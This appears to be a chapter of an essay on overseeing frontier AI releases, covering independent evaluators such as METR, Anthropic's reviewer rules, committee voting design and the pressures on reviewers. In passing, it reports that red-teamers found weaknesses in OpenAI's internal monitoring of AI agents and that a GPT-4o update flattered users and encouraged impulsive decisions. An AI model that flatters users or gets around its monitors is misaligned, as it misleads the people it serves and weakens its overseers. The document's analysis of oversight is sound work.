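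Later evidence is mixed. In 2026 METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, with the model's reasoning visible. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR called the resulting assessment preliminary. The access was more generous than a few days, but it would have been too short for a discovery that takes two months, and most of the evidence came from the company under review.

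OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). This helps testers only if they get the extra time. METR's *Updates* describes one case in which outsiders did have time to test. One METR employee and one from the research organisation Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents, and in October 2026 they reported a number of new weaknesses.

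### The Gujarat audit experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested what happens when inspectors no longer depend on the firms they inspect. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to choose and pay a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. An auditor who reported illegal emissions could expect to lose the client.

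The economists worked with the regulator and 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system that ran for two years, while the rest carried on as before. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
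- Technicians returned to a random sample of the sites and took the same readings again. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had matched the back-checks closely.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, low enough for a factory to pass but high enough to seem plausible. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as a legal one.

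Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year. They reported more honestly where the new rules applied and kept passing factories where the old ones did. That makes it hard to blame the problem on dishonest individuals, and it suggests that a developer can't solve it just by hiring people of good character. Factories under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Gujarat later adopted random assignment of auditors as policy.

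Because the trial was randomized, it is far stronger evidence of cause and effect than any interview with red-teamers. Its main weakness for anyone who wants to copy it is that the researchers introduced the changes as a package. The trial therefore can't show how much assigning auditors at random would achieve without back-checks, or how much back-checks would achieve without a change in who pays. The auditors also faced a simple commercial pressure in a market where false reports were normal. An AI evaluator who takes no fee has less reason to please the developer, although the prospect of testing the next model can create some of the same pressure.

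### What AI testing could copy

Back-checks would be easier for AI than for factories. Smoke changes from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of the model and let a second team repeat the first team's tests on it. The second team should repeat a random sample of all the tests, including those that found nothing, because a softened finding often looks like an empty result. The sample can be small. If a tester has played down ten findings and the second team repeats a random 20% of the work, the chance that it picks at least one of the ten is

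1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so failing to reproduce a result once wouldn't prove that the first tester was wrong. The second team would have to run each prompt many times and read the original logs.

A central pool is also feasible. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their size, whatever the tests find, and an independent body could pay the evaluators from it. Random assignment is harder, because few organisations can test a model for biological weapons risks and each of them needs security clearance. A workable version would vet five organisations in advance and draw two by lot for each model. The developer could still exclude an unsafe evaluator during vetting but couldn't pick the friendliest one for a particular launch.

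Bonuses for accuracy would be the hardest measure to carry over from pollution auditing to AI evaluation. A technician can check a pollution reading by measuring again, but nobody can measure whether a model's help with a weapon deserves a 2 or a 3. Paying evaluators to match a second grader would reward conformity, the same incentive that distorts raters' answers. The auditors in Gujarat also reported to a regulator with the power to punish. AI evaluators report mostly to the developer and the public, so even an honest report may change nothing.

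### How Anthropic chooses its reviewers

Anthropic publishes regular risk reports on its models, and its policy sets out who may review them. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic looks for reviewers who know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead and who have reasons to be candid. Their revenue, reputation and success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and everyone above them in the organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also must not have a family member, romantic partner or housemate at the company.

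Since April 2026, the choice of reviewer has also needed approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. In the same update, Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand an external review. Reviewers receive the full risk report, with only the redactions the law requires. They must keep confidential details secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

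On paper, these rules deal with several of the problems in Gujarat. Because the trust must approve reviewers, a product manager can't choose one privately, and a reviewer with other income depends less on Anthropic's goodwill. But Anthropic must carry out a full external review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers "highly capable" models and its redactions keep readers from judging the risk themselves. Anthropic decides which models are highly capable, so the dispute over its automated-research threshold also matters for oversight.

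The other weakness is timing, because external reviewers usually review a decision that executives have already made. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who administers the policy, approve a risk report before it goes to the board and the trust. External reviewers get it within a week after that, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust look at the report. But METR published its comments on the automated-research sections of the February and August 2026 reports in May and November, more than two months later in both cases. By November Anthropic had released newer models.

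### What METR could see and publish

METR has worked with Anthropic under several sets of terms, which differ most in what Anthropic could do to the text.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of tests of Mythos 5.1 (September) | Ten business days with the model, benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
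| Review of the misalignment section of the August risk report (October) | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto publication or redact any part |
| Assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research (November) | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | Could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| Terms announced in October | Access like an employee's | Can redact only information in categories set in advance, and has no veto |

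A developer with a veto doesn't always use it. In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had changed none of their conclusions. They made minor wording changes and improved their methods after feedback from Anthropic. But a reviewer who knows about a veto may write more cautiously from the start, and a list of later changes can't show that caution.

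Anthropic gave up the veto for its new arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presented the arrangement as a way to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company know, and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic may remove some information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

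The November assessment, which METR began in August, shows why the exact terms matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

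Readers can examine only part of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave an acceleration of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Most of the rest is hidden because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, although they could freely share their highest-level conclusions. The report includes a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help rival developers speed up.

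The reason for the redactions may be sincere. Internal figures on how a company trains its models would be valuable to rivals, and helping rivals go faster could itself be dangerous. But almost any useful evidence on this subject would also help a competitor, so there is no obvious limit to what this reason could justify redacting. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

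### Whether METR's reviews were independent

METR was more critical of Anthropic's reports than a compliant reviewer would have been. In May, it said publicly that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November, it questioned how the August report had described the acceleration. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but the private version was less definite, as Brinsa describes. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that describing the figure as roughly 2 would have been more informative.

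Only someone with both versions could have found that difference, which is a strong argument for giving reviewers private access. The public also didn't learn about it until November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, so the delay probably did no direct harm. If the models had been more dangerous, readers of the August report would have had a more reassuring picture than the company did for more than two months.

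SE Gyges doubts that METR can be independent at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that accounting rules would probably make METR step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's criteria exclude partners, relatives and housemates, but not friends or people who share an office building.

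The objection about revocable access is correct, and funding doesn't resolve it. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it hardly needs an evaluation fee, but it does need access to the companies' models. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have supplied it. Still, METR's record is some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a company it depends on. One of its staff published new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, and the critical review followed in May. In August Anthropic gave METR more access. But this is only one evaluator, and a prominent one that journalists and politicians watch. A small biosecurity group might be treated differently.

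Social ties are more worrying as a source of shared mistakes than as a source of dishonesty. METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks with data that Anthropic had collected and heard its staff interpret it. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Since both had read the same evidence, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who had measured the acceleration separately. METR's team was not unanimous, which is mildly reassuring, because a group that had simply absorbed the company's view would have disagreed less.

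Readers have guessed at what the hidden evidence shows. Zvi Mowshowitz, author of a widely read AI newsletter, thought METR was implying that it made a stronger case for acceleration than the public evidence did (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). He regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of what might slow progress, and endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Cotra had argued in September that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to "verify" safety as auditors verify accounts, and that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgments they can't inspect. An easier step than a subpoena would be to give a second evaluator the same private evidence and have it seal its own estimate before reading METR's.

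### Terms to settle before testing begins

Each way of softening a finding needs a different protection, and the developer and the testers should agree on all the protections before there are any results to dispute.

Testers should log each finding before they discuss it with the launch team. Each entry should include the prompts, the outputs, the model version, the number of attempts and the tester's severity grade. The software should lock the entry when the tester submits it. If a product manager explains in a debrief that a planned filter will block the problem, the tester can add a second grade with the reason, and the release committee sees both. Anyone who finds an urgent danger should tell a security officer the same day, without waiting for the log to close. The log will contain dangerous material, so it needs tighter access controls than an ordinary bug tracker.

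People outside the launch team should set the official severity grade. At least two should grade separately, without seeing the tester's name, the launch date or each other's grades. The chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 differed by three levels on a five-level scale, so a single grade depends heavily on who gives it. Because outsiders may misunderstand how the product works, the launch team should be able to correct facts in a written note that stays attached to the finding, but not to negotiate the grade.

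A contract should settle publication rights before the evaluator gets access. It should list the kinds of information the developer may remove and set a deadline, such as 30 days, after which the evaluator may publish. It should also let the evaluator mark each removal and disclose whether a conclusion depended on the removed material. The developer can point out factual errors, but the evaluator decides what to change. If attackers could use a weakness, both sides can agree to withhold its details until the developer has fixed it. A category such as "commercially sensitive" can cover almost anything, so a third party has to settle disputes about it. At Anthropic, the trust that approves the reviewers could do this.

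Evaluators should keep their access to a developer's models after they report bad results. The developer could promise an evaluator access to its next three major models, or to every model for two years, with the same notice and the same tools each time. It could end the arrangement early only for a breach such as leaking secrets, and only if an outside arbiter agreed. Independent researchers who test public products need a simpler guarantee. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Such a promise would have helped Southen. It does less for an employee, who also has to think about promotion and may need the protection of whistleblower law. A guarantee of access can also tie a developer to a careless evaluator, so the contract should set minimum standards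 for the work.

The testers' report should list every planned test, including any left unfinished, and record who cut those and why. A committee will feel safer reading "no serious findings" than reading "no serious findings in 31 of 40 planned tests; nine not run because access ended on Friday". Testers can write the longer version in a minute, even under a tight deadline. It doesn't accuse anyone, and it lets the committee decide whether to wait for the other nine tests.

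## How a release committee should speak and vote

A release committee told that 31 of 40 planned tests are finished still has to decide whether to wait for the other nine. Its decision can depend on who speaks first and whether members vote before or after hearing each other. AI companies hold these discussions in private, so most of the evidence comes from economic theory, drug regulation, central banking and academic peer review. The main AI case is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI released and withdrew within days.

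### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Experts who draft a risk report, and staff who comment on it |
| Decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Power above them | The board may reverse a decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report in one case |

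At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The same person appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and may reappoint them. A member who often opposes launches therefore needs reappointment by someone who may want to launch. The framework also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is sensible management, but it gives members a reason to hesitate before recommending a long delay.

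The framework doesn't name the group's members. In April 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported that Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group, and Axios listed her among several safety leaders who had recently left as of August 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report.

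The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand information. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) doubts the committee's strength, writing that it "supposedly" has an effective right of approval that includes halting releases. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, but the existing version still applied on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

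At Anthropic, the board and the trust must approve the risk report only when the argument about competitors plays a major role in the decision to proceed. Otherwise the two executives decide, then send the board and the trust the report with the staff's comments. Including the comments is a useful safeguard because a critic's objection can reach people who outrank the executives, though normally after the decision.

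Neither company's policy sets out how to vote or record dissent. OpenAI's chair makes "any final decisions needed" for the advisory group, and the framework has no quorum, vote count or speaking order. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but not each member's view. The chief executive could therefore receive the same recommendation whether the group was unanimous or the chair overrode most of its members. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and EU law, refers readers back to these rules. It adds a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the conditions under which the justification might fail. Anthropic's policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

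### Why voting in turn wastes evidence

Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a model in 1992 that shows how sensible people can follow one another even when they have no wish to please each other. Suppose five committee members must judge whether an AI model is safe. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and each wants her own vote to be right. They vote aloud, one after another, without giving reasons.

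The first member votes according to her evidence. If the second member's evidence agrees, he votes the same way. If it conflicts, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two members have voted "safe" and the third member's evidence points to danger. The first vote cancels out her evidence. The second vote may have come from a coin toss, but it probably reflects evidence of safety, so she votes "safe". She would have voted "safe" whatever her evidence was, so the fourth member learns nothing from her vote and faces the same choice she did. The fourth member and everyone after that vote "safe" too. Economists call this an informational cascade.

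The first two members both vote for the right answer with probability

0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.595

and both vote for the wrong one with probability

0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.195

In the remaining 21% of cases they split, their votes cancel out, and the next two members start afresh. A long sequence therefore settles on the right answer with probability 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%. If five members instead vote independently, the chance that at least three are right is

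10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

| Five members | Vote aloud in turn | Vote independently |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 75% | 84% |
| Vote is unanimous | 79% | 17% |
| A unanimous vote is right | 75% | 99% |

The lower rows matter most to a chief executive who sees only the result. A unanimous vote is nearly conclusive if members vote independently but is weak evidence if they vote in turn. A larger committee widens the gap in accuracy between the two methods, since nine independent voters are right 90% of the time and nine who vote in turn are still right only 75%.

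Real members usually give reasons for their votes. This would break many cascades, because a cascade rests on so little evidence that one new public fact can reverse it. The model also assumes that each member wants her own vote to be right. Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione showed in 2000 that, in some settings, members who care only about the group's decision can reveal as much information by voting in turn as by voting all at once.

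Laboratory results support the basic mechanism, but people herd less than the model predicts. In 1997 Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt had students guess in turn which of two urns an experimenter was drawing balls from. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where earlier guesses made them possible. Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 such experiments in 2010 and found that the average participant went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong were above two to one. This stubbornness cost participants money but gave later participants more information.

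### Hiding disagreement to look competent

Members who care about their reputations have a further reason to follow each other. In David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's 1990 model of investment, some managers are able and others are not, and nobody knows which are which. Able managers tend to receive the same information because they all see something true, while the others receive unrelated noise. Observers therefore suspect that at least one manager is incompetent when two disagree, but can blame bad luck when two agree and turn out to be wrong. As a result, the second manager can gain by copying the first even when his own evidence supports a different decision.

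Reviewers have an incentive to vote with the majority on a release. A reviewer who joins six colleagues in approving a model that later causes harm can say that every expert missed the problem. If she alone opposes a launch that goes well, people may remember her as the person who nearly delayed it for nothing. The incentive would be weaker if the company judged reviewers by the quality of their reasons before it knew how the launch turned out.

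In *On Committees of Experts* (2007), Bauke Visser and Otto Swank modelled a committee whose members share information before voting and care about both the decision and appearing well informed. Because outsiders treat disagreement as a sign that some members are poorly informed, the committee presents a united front. Concern for reputation also makes the unconventional decision more attractive, since outsiders assume that a committee would depart from the expected choice only if its members had strong evidence. Where release is the expected choice, this effect would favour delay.

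In Visser and Swank's model, committee members with similar aims may share what they know and then agree in public, whereas members with very different aims may distort their evidence during the discussion. A head of product and a head of safety could easily have very different aims. An outsider who hears only that the committee agreed can't tell whether its members shared their evidence frankly or distorted it, which is a reason to collect written views before the discussion starts.

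### Drug panels, central banks and peer review

Expert panels advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve new drugs. Panel members used to vote in turn, and the agency became concerned that early votes influenced later ones. It began moving to simultaneous voting in 2007 and recommended the practice for all its panels in 2008. After the vote, each member states how they voted and why, for the public record. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2019), Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord analysed the panels' votes with a statistical model designed to separate herding, or following earlier votes, from the agreement that strong evidence would produce anyway. They concluded that some panellists had herded when they voted in turn.

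A simple comparison of the votes before and after the change would be less convincing. In 2007 Congress also tightened the rules on panellists' conflicts of interest, and the agency was under criticism over drugs that had proved dangerous after approval. The panels may have reviewed different drugs after the change, or been stricter. The change also doesn't show whether simultaneous voting led to better advice, because the right answer on a drug may take years to emerge. Still, the FDA's panels are probably the closest parallel to a release committee, since experts review a developer's evidence and advise whoever makes the decision.

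Committee members may disagree less openly when they expect others to read what they said. In 1993 most members of the US central bank's interest-rate committee learned that the bank had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the bank agreed to publish them after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members were less likely to voice disagreement with the chair's proposal after that. Formal votes had already understated disagreement. In an earlier study of meetings under Alan Greenspan, Meade found that members disagreed with the proposed interest rate in about 30% of their comments but voted against it less than 10% of the time.

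Publication also had benefits. In 2018 Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to analyse the language of the transcripts. They found that inexperienced members, who had the most reputation to build, prepared more thoroughly and cited more data after the change, but also conformed more. Their measure of influence suggested that the gain from better preparation outweighed the loss from conformity. Both effects could be weaker on a release committee, whose record might go only to the board rather than to the public.

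*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020), the most direct test of speaking order, found no evidence that a conference accepted more papers when the most favourable reviewer was asked to speak first, as it should have if people herded behind the first speaker. The researchers ran the trial at ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference, using borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed. They randomly divided the papers into two groups. For one group, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the online discussion and then invited the least favourable to contribute. For the other, they reversed the order. They invited both reviewers in each case to keep the same people in the discussion, so that any difference would come from the order.

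All the reviewers had submitted written reviews before the discussion, and Stelmakh and colleagues noted beforehand that this might anchor reviewers to their own opinions. The result therefore fits the case for sealed first judgments, though the trial had no comparison group without written reviews. No reviewer's manager was in the discussion. Stelmakh and colleagues cite earlier laboratory experiments suggesting that the first person to argue for an option has extra influence on a group.

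Seeing other people's scores can change experts' minds. In a 2019 experiment by Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues, medical researchers scored grant proposals, saw scores that supposedly came from other reviewers, and changed their own in nearly half of cases. Some of those changes may have been improvements. But a study by Hofer and colleagues (2000), as described by Stelmakh and colleagues, suggests that discussion doesn't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. Pairs of reviewers judged the quality of medical care and then discussed their judgments. Agreement rose within pairs but not between them. If discussion had led the pairs towards the right answer, agreement between pairs should have risen too.

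Books on management often explain bad committee decisions as "groupthink", a term the psychologist Irving Janis popularised in 1972. Janis studied foreign-policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and argued that close-knit groups under stress value unanimity over a realistic assessment of their options. Critics point out that he chose cases he already knew had gone badly. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller's 1993 review found little support for the full theory. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) analysed historical accounts of political decisions and found that faulty procedures predicted symptoms of groupthink, while how close-knit the group was did not. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, teams proposed more solutions when their leader invited discussion than when the leader pushed a preferred solution early on, and how well the members knew each other again made no difference.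 A company therefore has good reason to stop the leader of a review team from announcing a preference first, and little reason to break up the team because its members are friendly.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the results of automated tests had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the staff who tested it by talking to it reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

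OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the testers had only their impressions to set against the good results. The company considered whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and decided to release it. By Sunday it could see the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call".

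Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a sharper account of the warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told them that the team had said the version felt off. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the version's sycophancy. OpenAI says that hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts may be accurate if the Slack discussion never became a formal test result. A ballot requiring each tester to write a recommendation and a reason would have shown the decision-makers exactly what the testers objected to.

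Neither account shows that anyone pressed the testers to change their minds or that decision-makers copied each other. OpenAI describes measured results outweighing a vague concern, which could happen even if the reviewers were fully independent. But the measurements were not neutral. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the new version were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, which helped the business and made the update look successful. The sycophancy that worried the testers may have been part of what users liked.

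OpenAI then changed its process. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat problems such as deception or unreliability as reasons to block the launch, even when the only evidence of them is qualitative and user tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, a trial with volunteers before release. These changes give testers' impressions a formal place in the decision, but OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object or who decides whether an objection is serious enough to block a launch.

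### Running the meeting

The following procedure combines a sealed vote with a discussion. It would work for OpenAI's advisory group or for a panel advising Anthropic's two decision-makers, because the result goes to whoever makes the final decision.

1. Two working days before the meeting, a secretary from outside the launch team sends everyone the same documents, including a list of unfinished tests and the testers' own recommendations. The cover page gives no proposed decision.
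2. Each member privately writes a vote to release, release with conditions or hold. She adds her estimate, as a percentage, of the chance that the model crosses the relevant threshold, her main reason, and any fact she thinks the others may have missed. The software locks the ballot.
3. When all the ballots are in, the secretary shows the votes and reasons together, without names.
4. The committee discusses the facts that only one member mentioned, then the case for the less popular option. Junior members speak first and the chair last. The head of product answers factual questions and leaves before the committee debates the decision.
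5. Everyone votes again on a sealed ballot. Anyone who has changed her vote writes down what changed her mind.
6. The secretary sends both sets of votes and all the reasons to the decision-maker and to the board committee or trust.

Using percentages in the second step avoids the weakness of Anthropic's staff survey, whose answer options didn't distinguish a 40% chance from a 1% chance.

Asking for overlooked facts addresses a well-documented failure of group discussion. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies in which group members held different information. The groups spent far more time discussing information everyone already had than facts only one member knew. When members had to combine their separate facts to identify the best option, groups were much less likely to find it than groups whose members had all the facts from the start.

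Recording votes before and after discussion lets the committee benefit from the discussion without losing its members' original judgments. Suppose the first vote is five to four for holding the model and the second is eight to one for release. If the four who switched all cite a log showing that a dangerous result came from a broken test, the discussion probably improved their judgment. If they write only "persuaded by the discussion", the chief executive should ask what persuaded them before relying on the eight votes.

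Having members speak from most junior to most senior is a weaker protection by itself. It stops a junior member from simply repeating what her boss has said, but she may already know what the boss thinks, and the juniors can still follow each other. In a 2001 model of experts who care about their reputations, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen found that letting the least able speak first isn't always best. Sealed ballots cast before the discussion make the speaking order less important, because everyone has already committed to a view. The chair should still wait to speak, since a senior person's opening remarks can determine which facts the group discusses.

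The committee also has to decide how many votes it takes to recommend release. The table shows the chance of each kind of mistake for five independent members who are each right 70% of the time.

| Votes needed for release | Committee approves a dangerous model | Committee holds back a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 47% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 83% |

Requiring four votes makes sense if a dangerous release would be many times worse than a needless delay. Requiring all five may be less safe than it looks, because it may change how people vote. Under a unanimity rule, a member's vote changes the outcome only if the other four vote for release. She might reason that four colleagues are unlikely to be wrong and vote for release despite her own evidence. In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that this reasoning can make unanimous juries convict innocent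 people more often than juries that need fewer votes. The company should choose the number of votes required before the model's results are known, like any other part of the decision rule.

Each member spends about an hour on the first ballot, plus the time in the meeting. Committing to a view may make some members defend it too stubbornly, so the committee should treat a change of mind on the second ballot as normal. Lawyers may object that a written dissent could appear in a lawsuit after an accident. That risk is real, but a company that avoids written dissents to protect itself in court also hides them from its own board. For an urgent decision, members can still send one-line ballots to the secretary before joining a call.

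### Secret and open ballots

Whether members see each other's votes before casting their own is a separate decision from whether anyone later learns who voted which way. Simultaneous voting prevents cascades even if the chair reads out every name a minute later, as happens on the FDA's panels. But it doesn't remove reputational pressure, because a member who expects her vote to be disclosed can still vote for whatever she thinks the chair wants.

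A secret ballot reduces that pressure. In a 2018 laboratory experiment, Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes gave committee members a reason to appear competent and varied how much of their discussion and voting observers could see. Greater transparency made members worse at sharing and using their information, and error rates differed sharply from those under secrecy. Participants were somewhat more honest in the open than theory predicted, but not enough to offset the harm from transparency.

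Secret votes let a member approve every model for years without reading the test results, and a short experiment can't measure that harm. Preparation at the US central bank improved after 1993, which suggests that an audience makes people work harder. Secrecy is also hard to achieve in a small group. Colleagues may recognise the only virologist from the reasons she gives, and if all five members vote to hold a model, everyone knows how everyone voted.

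The committee and the chief executive can punish members for their votes, so a reasonable compromise is to show them the votes and reasons without names and give the named version to the board committee or trust, which mostly can't. The board could then notice if a member never gives a reason, or if the chief executive doesn't reappoint members who voted to delay. Hiding names from the chief executive matters especially at OpenAI, where the chief executive both receives the group's advice and appoints its members. Written reviews are harder to keep anonymous than votes because they contain far more clues to who wrote them.

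### Assigned and sincere dissenters

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the favoured option whatever she believes. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that people generally made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation.

A person who really disagrees seems to help a group more than a devil's advocate does. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) ran an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all members preferred the same option beforehand, and in others they disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already favour, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did. In experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues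 in 2001, sincere dissent also prompted more original thinking than role-played dissent.

Colleagues can dismiss an assigned devil's advocate's argument because they know she has to make it. She may also stop arguing once she has fulfilled the assignment, while a sincere dissenter keeps answering replies. The exercise can leave the group more confident than before, because its members feel they have heard the other side. But an assigned role carries less personal risk. A junior employee who would never oppose a launch under her own name may raise a serious problem if the chair has told her to look for one.

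The first sealed vote lets a committee use any sincere dissent. If anyone has voted to hold the model, the chair can have the group discuss that person's reasons in full without asking her to identify herself. Even a dissenter who was wrong made Asch's subjects more willing to contradict the majority. If the first vote is unanimous, the chair can assign someone to look for problems and give her a day with the test logs and a tester to help. She would then bring the committee new evidence, which her colleagues can't dismiss as easily as an objection she was told to make.

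## Repeated requests, deadlines and overruled reviewers

A vote to hold a model rarely ends the matter. The launch team can ask the reviewers to look again, take the question to a more senior executive, or wait until the launch is so close that any delay seems unreasonable. Some of these requests are legitimate, because reviewers make mistakes. Most of the evidence on how repeated requests affect a refusal comes from space flight and aviation, where official investigators could question the people involved. The evidence from AI companies consists of statements by current and former staff.

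### How a refusal wears away

Suppose a reviewer refuses to approve a model, and each time someone reopens the decision there is an independent 10% chance that she reverses it for reasons unrelated to the evidence. She may be tired, or a more persuasive colleague may have joined the meeting. The chance that she reverses her refusal within five rounds is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 1 − 0.59 = 0.41

So 41% of refusals turn into approvals without anyone learning anything new about the models, while all the approvals stand if nobody reopens them.

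The damage depends on how good the first decisions were. The table assumes that a company reviews 100 models, half of them dangerous, and that its reviewers judge 80% of each kind correctly.

| Company's practice | Dangerous models approved | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| First decisions stand | 10 | 10 |
| Only refusals are reopened, up to five times | 26 | 6 |
| Every decision is reopened five times | 20 | 20 |

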